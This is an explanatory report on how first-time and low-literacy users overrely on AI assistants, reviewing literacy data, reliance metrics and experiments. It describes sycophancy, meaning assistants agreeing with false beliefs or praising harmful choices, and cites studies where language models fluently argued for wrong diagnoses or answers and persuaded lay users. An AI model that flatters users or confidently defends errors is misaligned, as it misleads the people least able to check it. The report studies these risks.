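# Overreliance and sycophancy risks for first-time and low-literacy AI users

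## What do overreliance, sycophancy and low literacy mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user writes. The answers are fluent whether or not they are right, so a wrong answer shows few outward signs of error. Overreliance means following an AI's answer when it is wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user when the facts do not warrant it. Both can mislead even skilled people. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up.

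A common worry is that newcomers and people who read with difficulty are more exposed to these risks than lawyers, because someone who cannot check an answer can only accept or reject it. But "low literacy" can mean trouble with reading, little experience of digital tools, little knowledge of AI, or little knowledge of the subject in question. Some people have all of these difficulties and many have only one, and each removes a different defence against a bad answer.

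### The kinds of literacy

Reading literacy is the ability to read and use written text in daily life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests it in its Survey of Adult Skills. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 26% of adults aged 16 to 65 in the participating member countries scored at or below Level 1, near the bottom of the scale. Adults at Level 1 can follow a single page of up to a few hundred words if little on it distracts them. The 9% of adults below Level 1 can manage sentences and short, simple paragraphs. About 57% did not reach Level 3, whose description includes weighing several pieces of information for their credibility. The 57% figure may matter more for AI use than the 26% figure, because checking an answer against another page is a harder reading task than reading the answer.

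Worldwide figures use a much lower bar, usually whether a person can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) notes that passing that test does not show that someone can fill out a job application. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women.

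A hypothetical plumber knows boilers, uses his phone easily and doesn't overestimate chatbots, but he reads slowly. When he asks a chatbot about a fault code, it gives him five paragraphs. He stops after the second and misses the safety warning in the fourth.

Low scores do not always mean little schooling. In the 2023 survey, 1.7% of respondents could not take the full assessment because of a language barrier, and the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of them had a post-secondary qualification or higher. These people may read an assistant's answer well in another language.

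Digital literacy is the ability to find, use and judge information with digital tools. The European Commission's *DigComp 3.0* framework, from its Joint Research Centre, refers to "confident, critical and responsible use" of digital technologies and lists basic reading among the prerequisites. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 40% of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills in 2025. Cedefop's *Adults (16-74 year-olds) with at least basic digital skills (%)* explains that the indicator infers skill from the activities people report in five areas, such as communication and safety. Since 93% of people went online at least weekly, at least 33% of the population must be regular internet users who lack basic digital skills.

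Margaret, a retired librarian, reads anything she is given and follows AI news closely, but she has never owned a smartphone. When an assistant links to its source, she doesn't open the link because she doesn't know how to get back to the conversation.

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Deepak, an accountant, reads contracts all day and double-checks AI output at work, but he cannot tell which symptoms need a doctor tonight or which of two health websites to believe.

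AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are, what they can do and how they fail. *AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the EU AI Act's broader definition: the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower term "LLM literacy" for understanding that answers may be wrong, verifying sources and treating generated text with caution. This narrower literacy is closer to what protects a person asking a question at home. Ana, a nurse who is good with computers and patients, lacks it. She believes that the assistant copies its answers from a database that experts have checked.

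Subject knowledge is what a user already knows about the topic of a question, so it changes with every question. Ines, who tests chatbots for a living, asks one how inheritance works in the country where her aunt has just died. She knows how chatbots fail, but she doesn't know enough about inheritance in that country to tell whether the answer is wrong.

Digital skills depend on basic reading, so weaknesses in these skills tend to occur together. An experiment that compares "low-literacy" users with everyone else may therefore be measuring the effects of several weaknesses at once.

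Eurostat found that 35% of recent internet users in the EU had used generative AI in 2025, a category that also includes tools such as image generators. The share was 65% among those aged 16 to 24 and 14% among those aged 55 to 74. Many older internet users were therefore still potential first-time users, meaning people with little or no experience of AI assistants.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of adopting an AI's answer or doing what it recommends. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. One often occurs without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

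A woman who cannot read a letter from the tax office, and has nobody to ask, might photograph it, ask an AI assistant what it says, and pay the sum the assistant names. She might also truthfully say in a survey that she does not trust AI. Evidence about what people do should therefore count for more than evidence about how they feel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly concludes that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI when they should.

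### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe reliance better than one:

Overreliance = wrong answers the user follows ÷ all wrong answers the assistant gives

Underreliance = right answers the user rejects ÷ all right answers the assistant gives

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts 76 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. User C accepts 65 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

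| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| User B | 76 | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| User C | 65 | 16 | 80% | 19% |

B and C each accept 81 answers, but B can tell good answers from bad, while C accepts them almost at random. A study that recorded only how often people agreed with the assistant would show no difference between them.

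B may still end up with fewer right answers than A. A has 80. B has 76, plus any of the 15 rejected errors that B can replace with the right answer, and needs four of those to match A. Someone who senses that an answer is wrong but knows nothing about the subject may not manage four. Fewer right answers can still be the better result if rejecting a wrong one leads the person to call a pharmacist.

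If A cannot tell good answers from bad ones and would get only 30 of the 100 right alone, accepting everything is A's best policy. An overreliance rate of 100% means that A accepted every wrong answer, but it doesn't show that A reasoned badly.

Many experiments measure reliance more strictly by checking whether users change their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. This isolates the influence of the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes. If the user starts right and the AI is wrong, switching to the AI's answer is overreliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. If the user starts wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used similar counts to study teams that could consult two AIs while answering questions. Wrong advice misled the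 teams on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started right, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice.

The strict count is seriously incomplete for beginners, because the less a person knows, the fewer of their mistakes can register as overreliance. If A would have known the answer to 6 of the 20 questions on which the assistant erred, the strict count covers only those 6, although A acted on all 20 wrong answers. The set-up also differs from ordinary use, since people tend to ask an assistant because they do not have an answer yet. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design, in which participants typically answer first and see the advice afterwards. Twenty of the 22 tested "novices", but that label refers to expertise, not reading ability.

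### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, and automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may explain them. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, quote a 1996 description of it as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the machine does better.

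A person can follow a system's error without showing automation bias. The term fits Ana because she could have checked a drug dose in the ward's reference book and did not. Ines had nothing to check against. A reminder to double-check might therefore help Ana, but it would not help Ines unless she also had a source she could consult and understand.

Aversion to AI can also do harm. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a randomised study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors who could use ChatGPT, possibly because the doctors resisted good advice. A first-time user who hears only that chatbots make things up may likewise reject useful help.

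### Two forms of sycophancy

The first form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false belief. For example, a man writes that antibiotics will clear up his cold and asks whether he should finish an old packet, and the assistant says that sounds sensible. The second form is praising or validating the person, as when a woman describes cutting off her sister over a small debt and the assistant commends her for setting healthy boundaries.

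Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, describe both patterns but object to the term "sycophancy". They argue that a sycophant flatters to gain something, and a language model has nothing to gain. They prefer "complacent", which puts responsibility on the developers whose training methods reward agreement. Their point about motive is fair, but "sycophancy" is the established word and can describe a pattern in a model's output without implying a motive.

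The two forms need different tests. The antibiotics question has a right answer, so researchers can count how often users follow a wrong one. The quarrel between the sisters has no agreed answer, so researchers cannot calculate an overreliance rate for it. They have to look at other effects, such as whether the woman becomes surer that she was right or less willing to apologise.

The strict measure does not capture even the first form. The man was wrong both before and after he asked, so he never switched and fits none of the four outcomes, though he leaves more confident and takes the pills. Results from *AI, Take the Wheel* suggest that this kind of confirmation does affect people's decisions. When one of the two AIs backed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams passed up correct advice rose to 64.5%, even though the AI only happened to agree and was not flattering anyone.

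### From a wrong answer to harm

A wrong answer does damage only if several things happen in turn. The expected harm from one question is a product:

Expected harm = chance that the model errs × chance that the user follows the error × chance that nobody catches it in time × cost if nobody does

Each chance applies only if the step before it has happened. The second factor is the overreliance rate. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on earlier models in which this rate depends on how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. The other three factors depend mostly on things other than the user's judgment. The invented figures below start with one user and double one factor at a time.

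| What differs | Model errs | User follows | Nobody catches it | Cost | Expected harm per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison user | 10% | 50% | 40% | €100 | €2.00 |
| Less accurate answers | 20% | 50% | 40% | €100 | €4.00 |
| More overreliance | 10% | 100% | 40% | €100 | €4.00 |
| Fewer people to spot mistakes | 10% | 50% | 80% | €100 | €4.00 |
| Costlier mistakes | 10% | 50% | 40% | €200 | €4.00 |
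| Every factor a quarter higher | 12.5% | 62.5% | 50% | €125 | €4.88 |

Four different problems produce the same €4. A model may answer some users less accurately than others. Some users may follow more of its errors. Some may live alone, with nobody to check the letters. A wrong payment that annoys one household may also leave another unable to pay its rent. A group that suffers more harm is therefore not necessarily more gullible, and two groups that rely on AI equally may not be equally safe. In the last row, which may be the most realistic, no single difference is large, but the harm still more than doubles.

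The formula leaves out the harm done by rejecting good advice, which has to be calculated separately. It also doesn't obviously cover cases like Tomasz's. The answer he got about the boiler may have been entirely correct, but he went wrong because he never reached the warning. To include such cases, researchers would have to count an answer as an error whenever the user comes away with the wrong idea, which means asking people what they understood as well as marking what the model wrote.

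## Do people who know less about AI rely on it more?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know less about AI follow more of its errors. People who score badly on tests of AI knowledge are more willing to hand certain tasks to AI. But in a large experiment on following AI advice, people with the least background in AI followed it slightly less than people with a little background. Most of this research did not measure whether people accept wrong answers, and nearly all of it tested people who read well enough to fill in an online questionnaire.

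### Following advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples matched the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

Respondents had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with some or all of the identifying features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their first answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested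 or still in training.

The main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which people changed their answer after seeing a suggestion. On average, people switched in 23% of rounds. An adviser that is right half of the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the respondent is. So if people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

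Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI on a three-part index. Familiarity meant having heard about AI from friends, family or the news. Experience meant having done some programming, or having used an application and recognised it as AI. Knowledge meant the score on two quiz questions. It received half the weight of each other part because the questions were so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. The table gives the predicted rate of switching after AI advice.

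| Part of the index | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have also learned how it fails. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability.

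The curve is real but shallow, and it is less certain at high scores than the table suggests. The published equation gives 16% only for an index score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives roughly 19%. Where the curve peaks also depends on the method. Raw averages peak near the median score of 0.2, while the equation peaks at about 0.42, above the scores of at least three-quarters of respondents. If the equation is right, most people would have to learn a good deal about AI before more knowledge made them more cautious.

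A first-time user who has never heard of AI belongs at the left of the curve, slightly less ready than average to take its advice. But few people who open a chatbot in 2026 are likely to be that unfamiliar with AI. Margaret, the retired librarian, follows AI news closely but has hardly used any digital tools, so she scores well on familiarity and at the bottom on experience. Her figure in the table could be anywhere from 20% to 29%.

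Switching also isn't the same as overreliance, because many of the switches were from a wrong answer to a right one. A chart in the paper's appendix measures overreliance more directly by comparing switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one, among people who had got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right. Only about half of these switches were corrections among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. The newcomers resembled User C, who accepts good and bad answers almost at random. This is the experiment's best evidence that knowing about AI protects people, although few respondents scored near the top of the index.

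Skill at the task mattered at least as much as knowledge of AI. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. The most educated respondents switched about three percentage points more often than the least educated.

### Wanting AI to do the task

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. In four small polls conducted before those studies, most people predicted the opposite. All 36 insurance executives surveyed said they would aim AI products at people who know more about AI.

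"Receptivity" here means a person's inclination to use AI. The first study compared 27 countries and found that people in countries with more AI skills and jobs were less enthusiastic about AI products. The other six studies tested individuals' knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions, which is better than asking people to rate their own knowledge.

In one study, 234 undergraduates rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-step scale from not at all to submitting its text unchanged. Students who got ten more answers right on the 25-question test of AI knowledge rated their use about half a step lower on average. In another study, 401 online workers reported how often they had used AI tools in the past six months. Those who knew less about AI tended to have used them more, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and readiness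 to adopt new technology. A third study asked 1,006 Americans, selected to match the national population, whether they would prefer a human or an AI for tasks such as inventing a recipe or suggesting what to do on a date. People who knew less about AI tended to favor it more.

The link appeared repeatedly but was never large. In the five studies that compared people's overall receptivity with their scores on a test of AI knowledge, knowledge accounted for about 0.5% to 10% of the differences in receptivity. The figure was highest in the national sample.

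Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who knew less about AI agreed more, and people who agreed more were keener to use it. However, the researchers estimate that this sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link in the national sample.

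Less informed people were also more afraid of AI's effects on humanity and rated it as less capable, yet they were keener on it. Researchers who asked only whether people thought AI was competent or safe would therefore have wrongly expected better informed people to be more enthusiastic.

The kind of task made a big difference. When 1,099 people considered 26 tasks, the gap between more and less informed people shrank for tasks that seemed to call for data and calculation. The last study paired similar jobs, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and checking facts for one. Less informed people were keener on AI for jobs that seem to need human qualities, like the opinion piece, while better informed people were keener on it for jobs like fact-checking.

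That reversal limits what we can learn from the research about wrong answers, because the link often weakens or reverses for tasks that have a right answer. The sense of magic may matter more when someone wants comfort after a quarrel than when they want a tax letter explained, because they are asking for what looks like sympathy rather than for facts.

A person can strongly want to use AI without overrelying on it. How much people use AI determines how many errors they meet, but not what share of those errors they follow. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong. One user asks it 40 questions a week and follows a quarter of the wrong answers. Another asks 10 and follows every wrong answer. Both follow one wrong answer a week. Tully and colleagues measured something like people's enthusiasm for using AI, but not how readily they follow its wrong answers. The top of the students'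 scale, handing in the text unchecked, came closest, but it recorded a stated intention rather than behavior.

### Judging one's own work

Knowing more about AI may lead people to overestimate how well they perform with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants worked with ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message per problem. On average, they got 13 right but believed they had got 16.5 right. The group was well educated, with 68% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

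ChatGPT helped, since a large earlier sample had averaged 9.5 without it. But ChatGPT averaged 13.7 on its own, so participants would have scored slightly higher on average by always copying its answers. The researchers judged from participants' own descriptions that 145 of the 246 had relied on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

At the end, participants rated their own AI literacy, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The parts of the scale about judging AI critically and using it in practice had no clear link with overestimation. These results support a weaker claim than the co-author Robin Welsch's statement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", quoted in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive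 performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

Self-ratings are a further weakness. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may well overrate their test scores too, in which case both ratings reflect the same overconfidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives some reason for this concern. It found that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how well they managed their use of a language model in a science task nor how well they did on it.

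Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with 452 people, half of whom did not have ChatGPT, and promised a bonus for accurate estimates of their scores. The group with ChatGPT overestimated its score by 3.8 points and the group without it by 3.9, so the overestimation was not clearly due to AI.

People who rated their AI knowledge highly scored about the same as everyone else in the first experiment, so this evidence doesn't show that they follow more bad answers. False confidence could still do harm later, because someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it. Participants were only slightly less confident when they were wrong, averaging 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 82 when they were right.

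### Early users of chatbots

Two studies of people who were fairly new to chatbots produced results that seem to conflict. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations between ChatGPT and 182 students at a private American university in autumn 2023. The students took short quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, with ChatGPT replacing their usual peer tutors for half an hour. Almost half of the students used it for one question and then stopped.

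The researchers conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI, partly because students ignored good advice and then failed 46 times, but followed wrong advice and then failed only 13 times. However, ChatGPT was wrong in only 56 of the conversations, so students had far fewer chances to follow wrong advice. Comparing rates instead of counts gives a different result.

| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Rate |
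|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 | 62% |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 | 54% |

By this measure, the students' overreliance was 54% and their underreliance was 38%. They used ChatGPT sparingly, but when they did, they followed its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones.

The 54% figure may be too high. Another AI model labeled whether each student had followed the advice, and its labels matched those of human judges in a little over 85% of test cases. Of the 30 students labeled as following a wrong answer, 17 still got the question right, which suggests that some of those labels are mistaken. Counting only the other 13 lowers the rate to 23%.

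Students also gave a wrong final answer in 66 of the 131 conversations where they followed a correct answer from ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT correctly explained that a change in entropy equals heat divided by temperature. The student trusted the formula but didn't know enough physics to apply it, and divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins.

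Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, found that participants followed AI assistants much more closely. Sixteen people completed tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants, one a plain version of ChatGPT and the other with access to the software's documentation. None was an AI expert, though ten had used ChatGPT before and ten had a master's degree or doctorate.

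The plain assistant's guidance was 38% accurate for the PowerPoint tasks and 45% for the Excel tasks, while the other assistant's was about 65% accurate for both. Participants often followed the instructions word for word, whether or not they were correct, and nobody finished any of the tasks. Even so, half of them considered the plain assistant accurate on the PowerPoint tasks. Only three of the 16 recognised that such an assistant does not always give factual information.

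One participant went looking for a "zigzag" animation that PowerPoint does not have. The missing menu item was direct evidence that the instructions were wrong, but several participants who ran into similar problems blamed their own unfamiliarity with the software. But Khurana and colleagues had told participants to use the assistants, so the study cannot show how readily they would have followed the advice on their own. The students could fall back on what they had learned in class, which may explain much of the difference. Neither study compared newcomers with experienced users of AI.

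### Does deference fade with use?

Horowitz and Kahn's curve cannot show whether people learn from bad answers, because it compares different people at one point in time. Someone who starts out wary may become more trusting after a few months of use and then more careful, as the curve suggests, or may stay wary.

The students showed little sign of learning quickly from one question to the next. Among the paper's 20 most common patterns of use, those that cover two questions include 13 students who first followed good advice to a right answer. Only three of them did so again on the next question. But half an hour is a short time to change a habit, and the students had no reason to study ChatGPT's failings.

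In Tully and colleagues' survey of past use, frequent users knew less about AI than less frequent users did. This is slightly discouraging for the idea that using AI teaches people how it works, but the survey measured people only once, so it can't show whether any individual had learned something. The researchers expect enthusiasm for AI to fall as public knowledge grows, and call for studies that follow people over time.

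Using AI could also make people more likely to defer to it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective use of AI to weaker monitoring of one's own thinking, especially among novices. One proposed reason is that an instant, fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts a person to stop and check. But heavy use need not be unreflective, and even someone who rarely uses an assistant can believe everything it says.

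Whether people learn from experience to check an assistant probably depends largely on whether they notice its mistakes. A user will notice a missing menu item within a minute, though they must also realize the assistant was at fault. A wrong answer about inheritance may not cause trouble for years, and Ines might never connect that trouble to the chatbot. Better models could make checking harder to learn. If an assistant is right for weeks, checking it starts to seem like wasted effort, and the user may be out of practice when it makes a serious mistake. Training may work faster than experience, since the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* had clearer effects on what students did than on how they rated themselves.

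### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the same words.

| Study | What counted as knowing about AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly exposure, plus two quiz questions | Changing an answer after advice |
| Tully and colleagues | Test scores, or national AI skills and jobs | Wish to use AI, or past use |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Error in judging one's own score |
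| Zheng and colleagues | No comparison; students new to ChatGPT | Following right and wrong answers |
| Khurana and colleagues | No comparison; people without AI expertise | Success at software tasks, and views of the assistant |

The findings differ most for the lowest scorers, who were slightly wary of AI in Horowitz and Kahn's study but the most enthusiastic in Tully and colleagues' work. These may be different kinds of people. Someone who hears about AI every day and uses it every week can still fail a test on how it works. That person would score near the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's index and near the bottom of Tully and colleagues' scale, and both sets of results would predict that they would readily turn to AI. Ana, who thinks her assistant copies from a database that experts have checked, could easily be such a person. Someone who has barely heard of AI is in a different position,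 even though the two might get the same score on a test of AI knowledge.

The tasks differed too. Identifying an aircraft has a right answer, and for tasks like that, Tully and colleagues found that knowing less about AI made people less keen to use it, or at least not much keener.

The worry that people who know less about AI rely on it more is partly right. People who have been exposed to AI but don't understand it well seem more willing to use it and defer to its advice somewhat more. Complete newcomers are probably a little more hesitant at first, but worse at telling good advice from bad. The evidence on newcomers comes largely from one experiment with aircraft, in which the adviser gave a verdict without reasons. Chatbots also give reasons, and newcomers may find that kind of advice harder to resist.

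## Are people who know less about a subject misled more by confident wrong answers?

People who know less about a subject seem to follow more wrong advice about it, and fluent explanations make that advice harder for them to reject. The fullest evidence comes from an experiment on skin disease, in which written explanations made lay people more likely to accept an AI's verdict whether or not it was right. Medical training seems to weaken this effect, though probably by less than published accounts of the experiment suggest. The separate question of whether a confident tone has more influence on people who know less is harder to answer.

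Participants in this research were mostly students, professionals and members of online panels, so the results are about subject knowledge among people who read comfortably.

### Early experiments on automation bias

Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, described a simple flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Its users knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

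When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 2.4 times out of six on average, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 3.9 times out of six (65%), although the instruments in front of them showed the mistake. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still handled more events correctly overall than the students without the aid, 89 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.

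Like Ana, these students failed to check information they understood, so the experiment can't show what happens to people like Ines, who lack the knowledge to check.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no clear effect. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember signals that they had expected but that had not been there.

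A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found conflicting evidence on how experience affects reliance on technology, according to *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient safety article in PSQH. People relied on technology less as they grew more experienced and more confident in their own decisions. But familiarity with a system could also lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. The conflict may arise partly because "experience" is used for both knowledge of a subject and familiarity with a tool. A doctor can gain both in the same year, and they may have opposite effects on reliance.

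### How the skin-disease experiment worked

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the role of subject knowledge more closely in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a later version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They showed each of three groups photographs of light and dark skin.

| | Lay people | Medical students | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
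| Participants | 623 | 320 | 153 |
| Task | Decide whether a mole is melanoma or harmless | Name the disease, with up to three guesses | Name the disease, with up to three guesses |
| Photographs each | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| How often the AI was right | 83.3% | About 79% | About 79% |

Lay people and physicians therefore did different tasks, and only the students and physicians can be compared directly. The lay people were 33 years old on average and came from Facebook groups and an online panel. Before they started, they read a guide to the warning signs of melanoma and practised on two examples.

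Each participant saw one of four kinds of AI advice. The simplest gave only a prediction and the AI's level of confidence. A second added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a third added similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The last added a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could also process images.

A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V was instructed to explain it briefly and list only signs it was certain of. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore argued for it anyway. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V's tone more confident. An assistant that makes its own diagnosis from a photograph might make different mistakes, but it could defend them just as fluently.

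The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, people decided alone, then saw the advice and decided again. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then the researchers hid it and asked them to reconsider.

### What happened to lay people

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. They would have reached 83.3% by copying every AI prediction. The table shows how each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

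| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Net gain when the AI is 83.3% accurate | AI accuracy at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.2 | 61% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.6 | 61% |

The net gain weighs each effect by how often it occurs:

Net gain = AI accuracy × gain when right − AI error rate × loss when wrong

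For written reasons, the average gain is 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1, or about 7.6 points. The gain falls to zero at an AI accuracy of 21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 13.4), or about 61%. Below that, the average lay person would do better without the AI, if the effects of right and wrong answers stayed the same.

The break-even point is almost identical for all four kinds of advice. Written reasons made people follow the AI more, which increased both the gains and the losses. On these figures, someone who cared only about the average number of right answers would add reasons to a bare prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

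But nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where average accuracy rose by 11 points. For melanoma it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. This matters because someone who mistakes melanoma for a harmless mole may not see a doctor when they need to, which is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment.

Wrong advice caused larger losses than right advice caused gains. The likelier reason is that people had more right judgements to lose than wrong ones to correct, rather than that wrong advice was more persuasive. Suppose that they would have been right 70% of the time on both kinds of photograph. When the AI was right, only 30 in every 100 judgements needed correcting, and written reasons produced a net 13.4 corrections, or 45% of them. When the AI was wrong, 70 in every 100 judgements were at risk, and people lost a net 21.1, or 30%. On that assumption,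 lay people could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

People who can only guess have few right answers to lose, so a drop in accuracy understates how readily they follow wrong ones. The strict measure of overreliance has the same problem.

The evidence that written reasons misled people more is moderately strong. Xu and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell 4.8 points further with written reasons than with a prediction alone, after adjusting for people's characteristics. The plausible range was 0.3 to 9.3 points.

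The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little to lay people. Three dermatologists rated them for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanations were rated poor, lay people still gained 12 points more from written explanations than from heat maps. Zewe reports in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Non-experts were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

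### Would people notice a bad AI?

The break-even calculation assumes that people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily. That would be unrealistic if they noticed its mistakes and followed it less, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people often don't adjust this way unless someone tells them the right answers.

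The researchers gave people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, chosen because people find them hard. In a trial run with 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while average confidence was 64%. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. It had a record of always arguing for the right answer for some participants and the wrong answer for others.

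| | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| Participants did not learn it | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. With feedback, people soon became suspicious of the bad model. Their reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

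People rarely get such prompt feedback at home, so the assumption that they would follow a worse AI just as readily may be more realistic than it seems. But people who know the subject can provide some of that feedback themselves by recognising mistakes as they read.

### How much did medical training protect people?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. They may be "resilient to incorrect AI explanations", as Zewe's article describes them, but this result is weak evidence of that because they had very little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If the photographs the AI got wrong were of ordinary difficulty, a physician who copied every wrong suggestion would have lost only about 11.5 percentage points, while lay people could have lost about 70.

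The physicians' caution also made them less accurate. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but copying the AI would have made it right about 79% of the time. When the researchers counted all three guesses, accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%, so many physicians probably listed the AI's diagnosis below their own. By this measure, they underrelied on the AI far more than lay people did.

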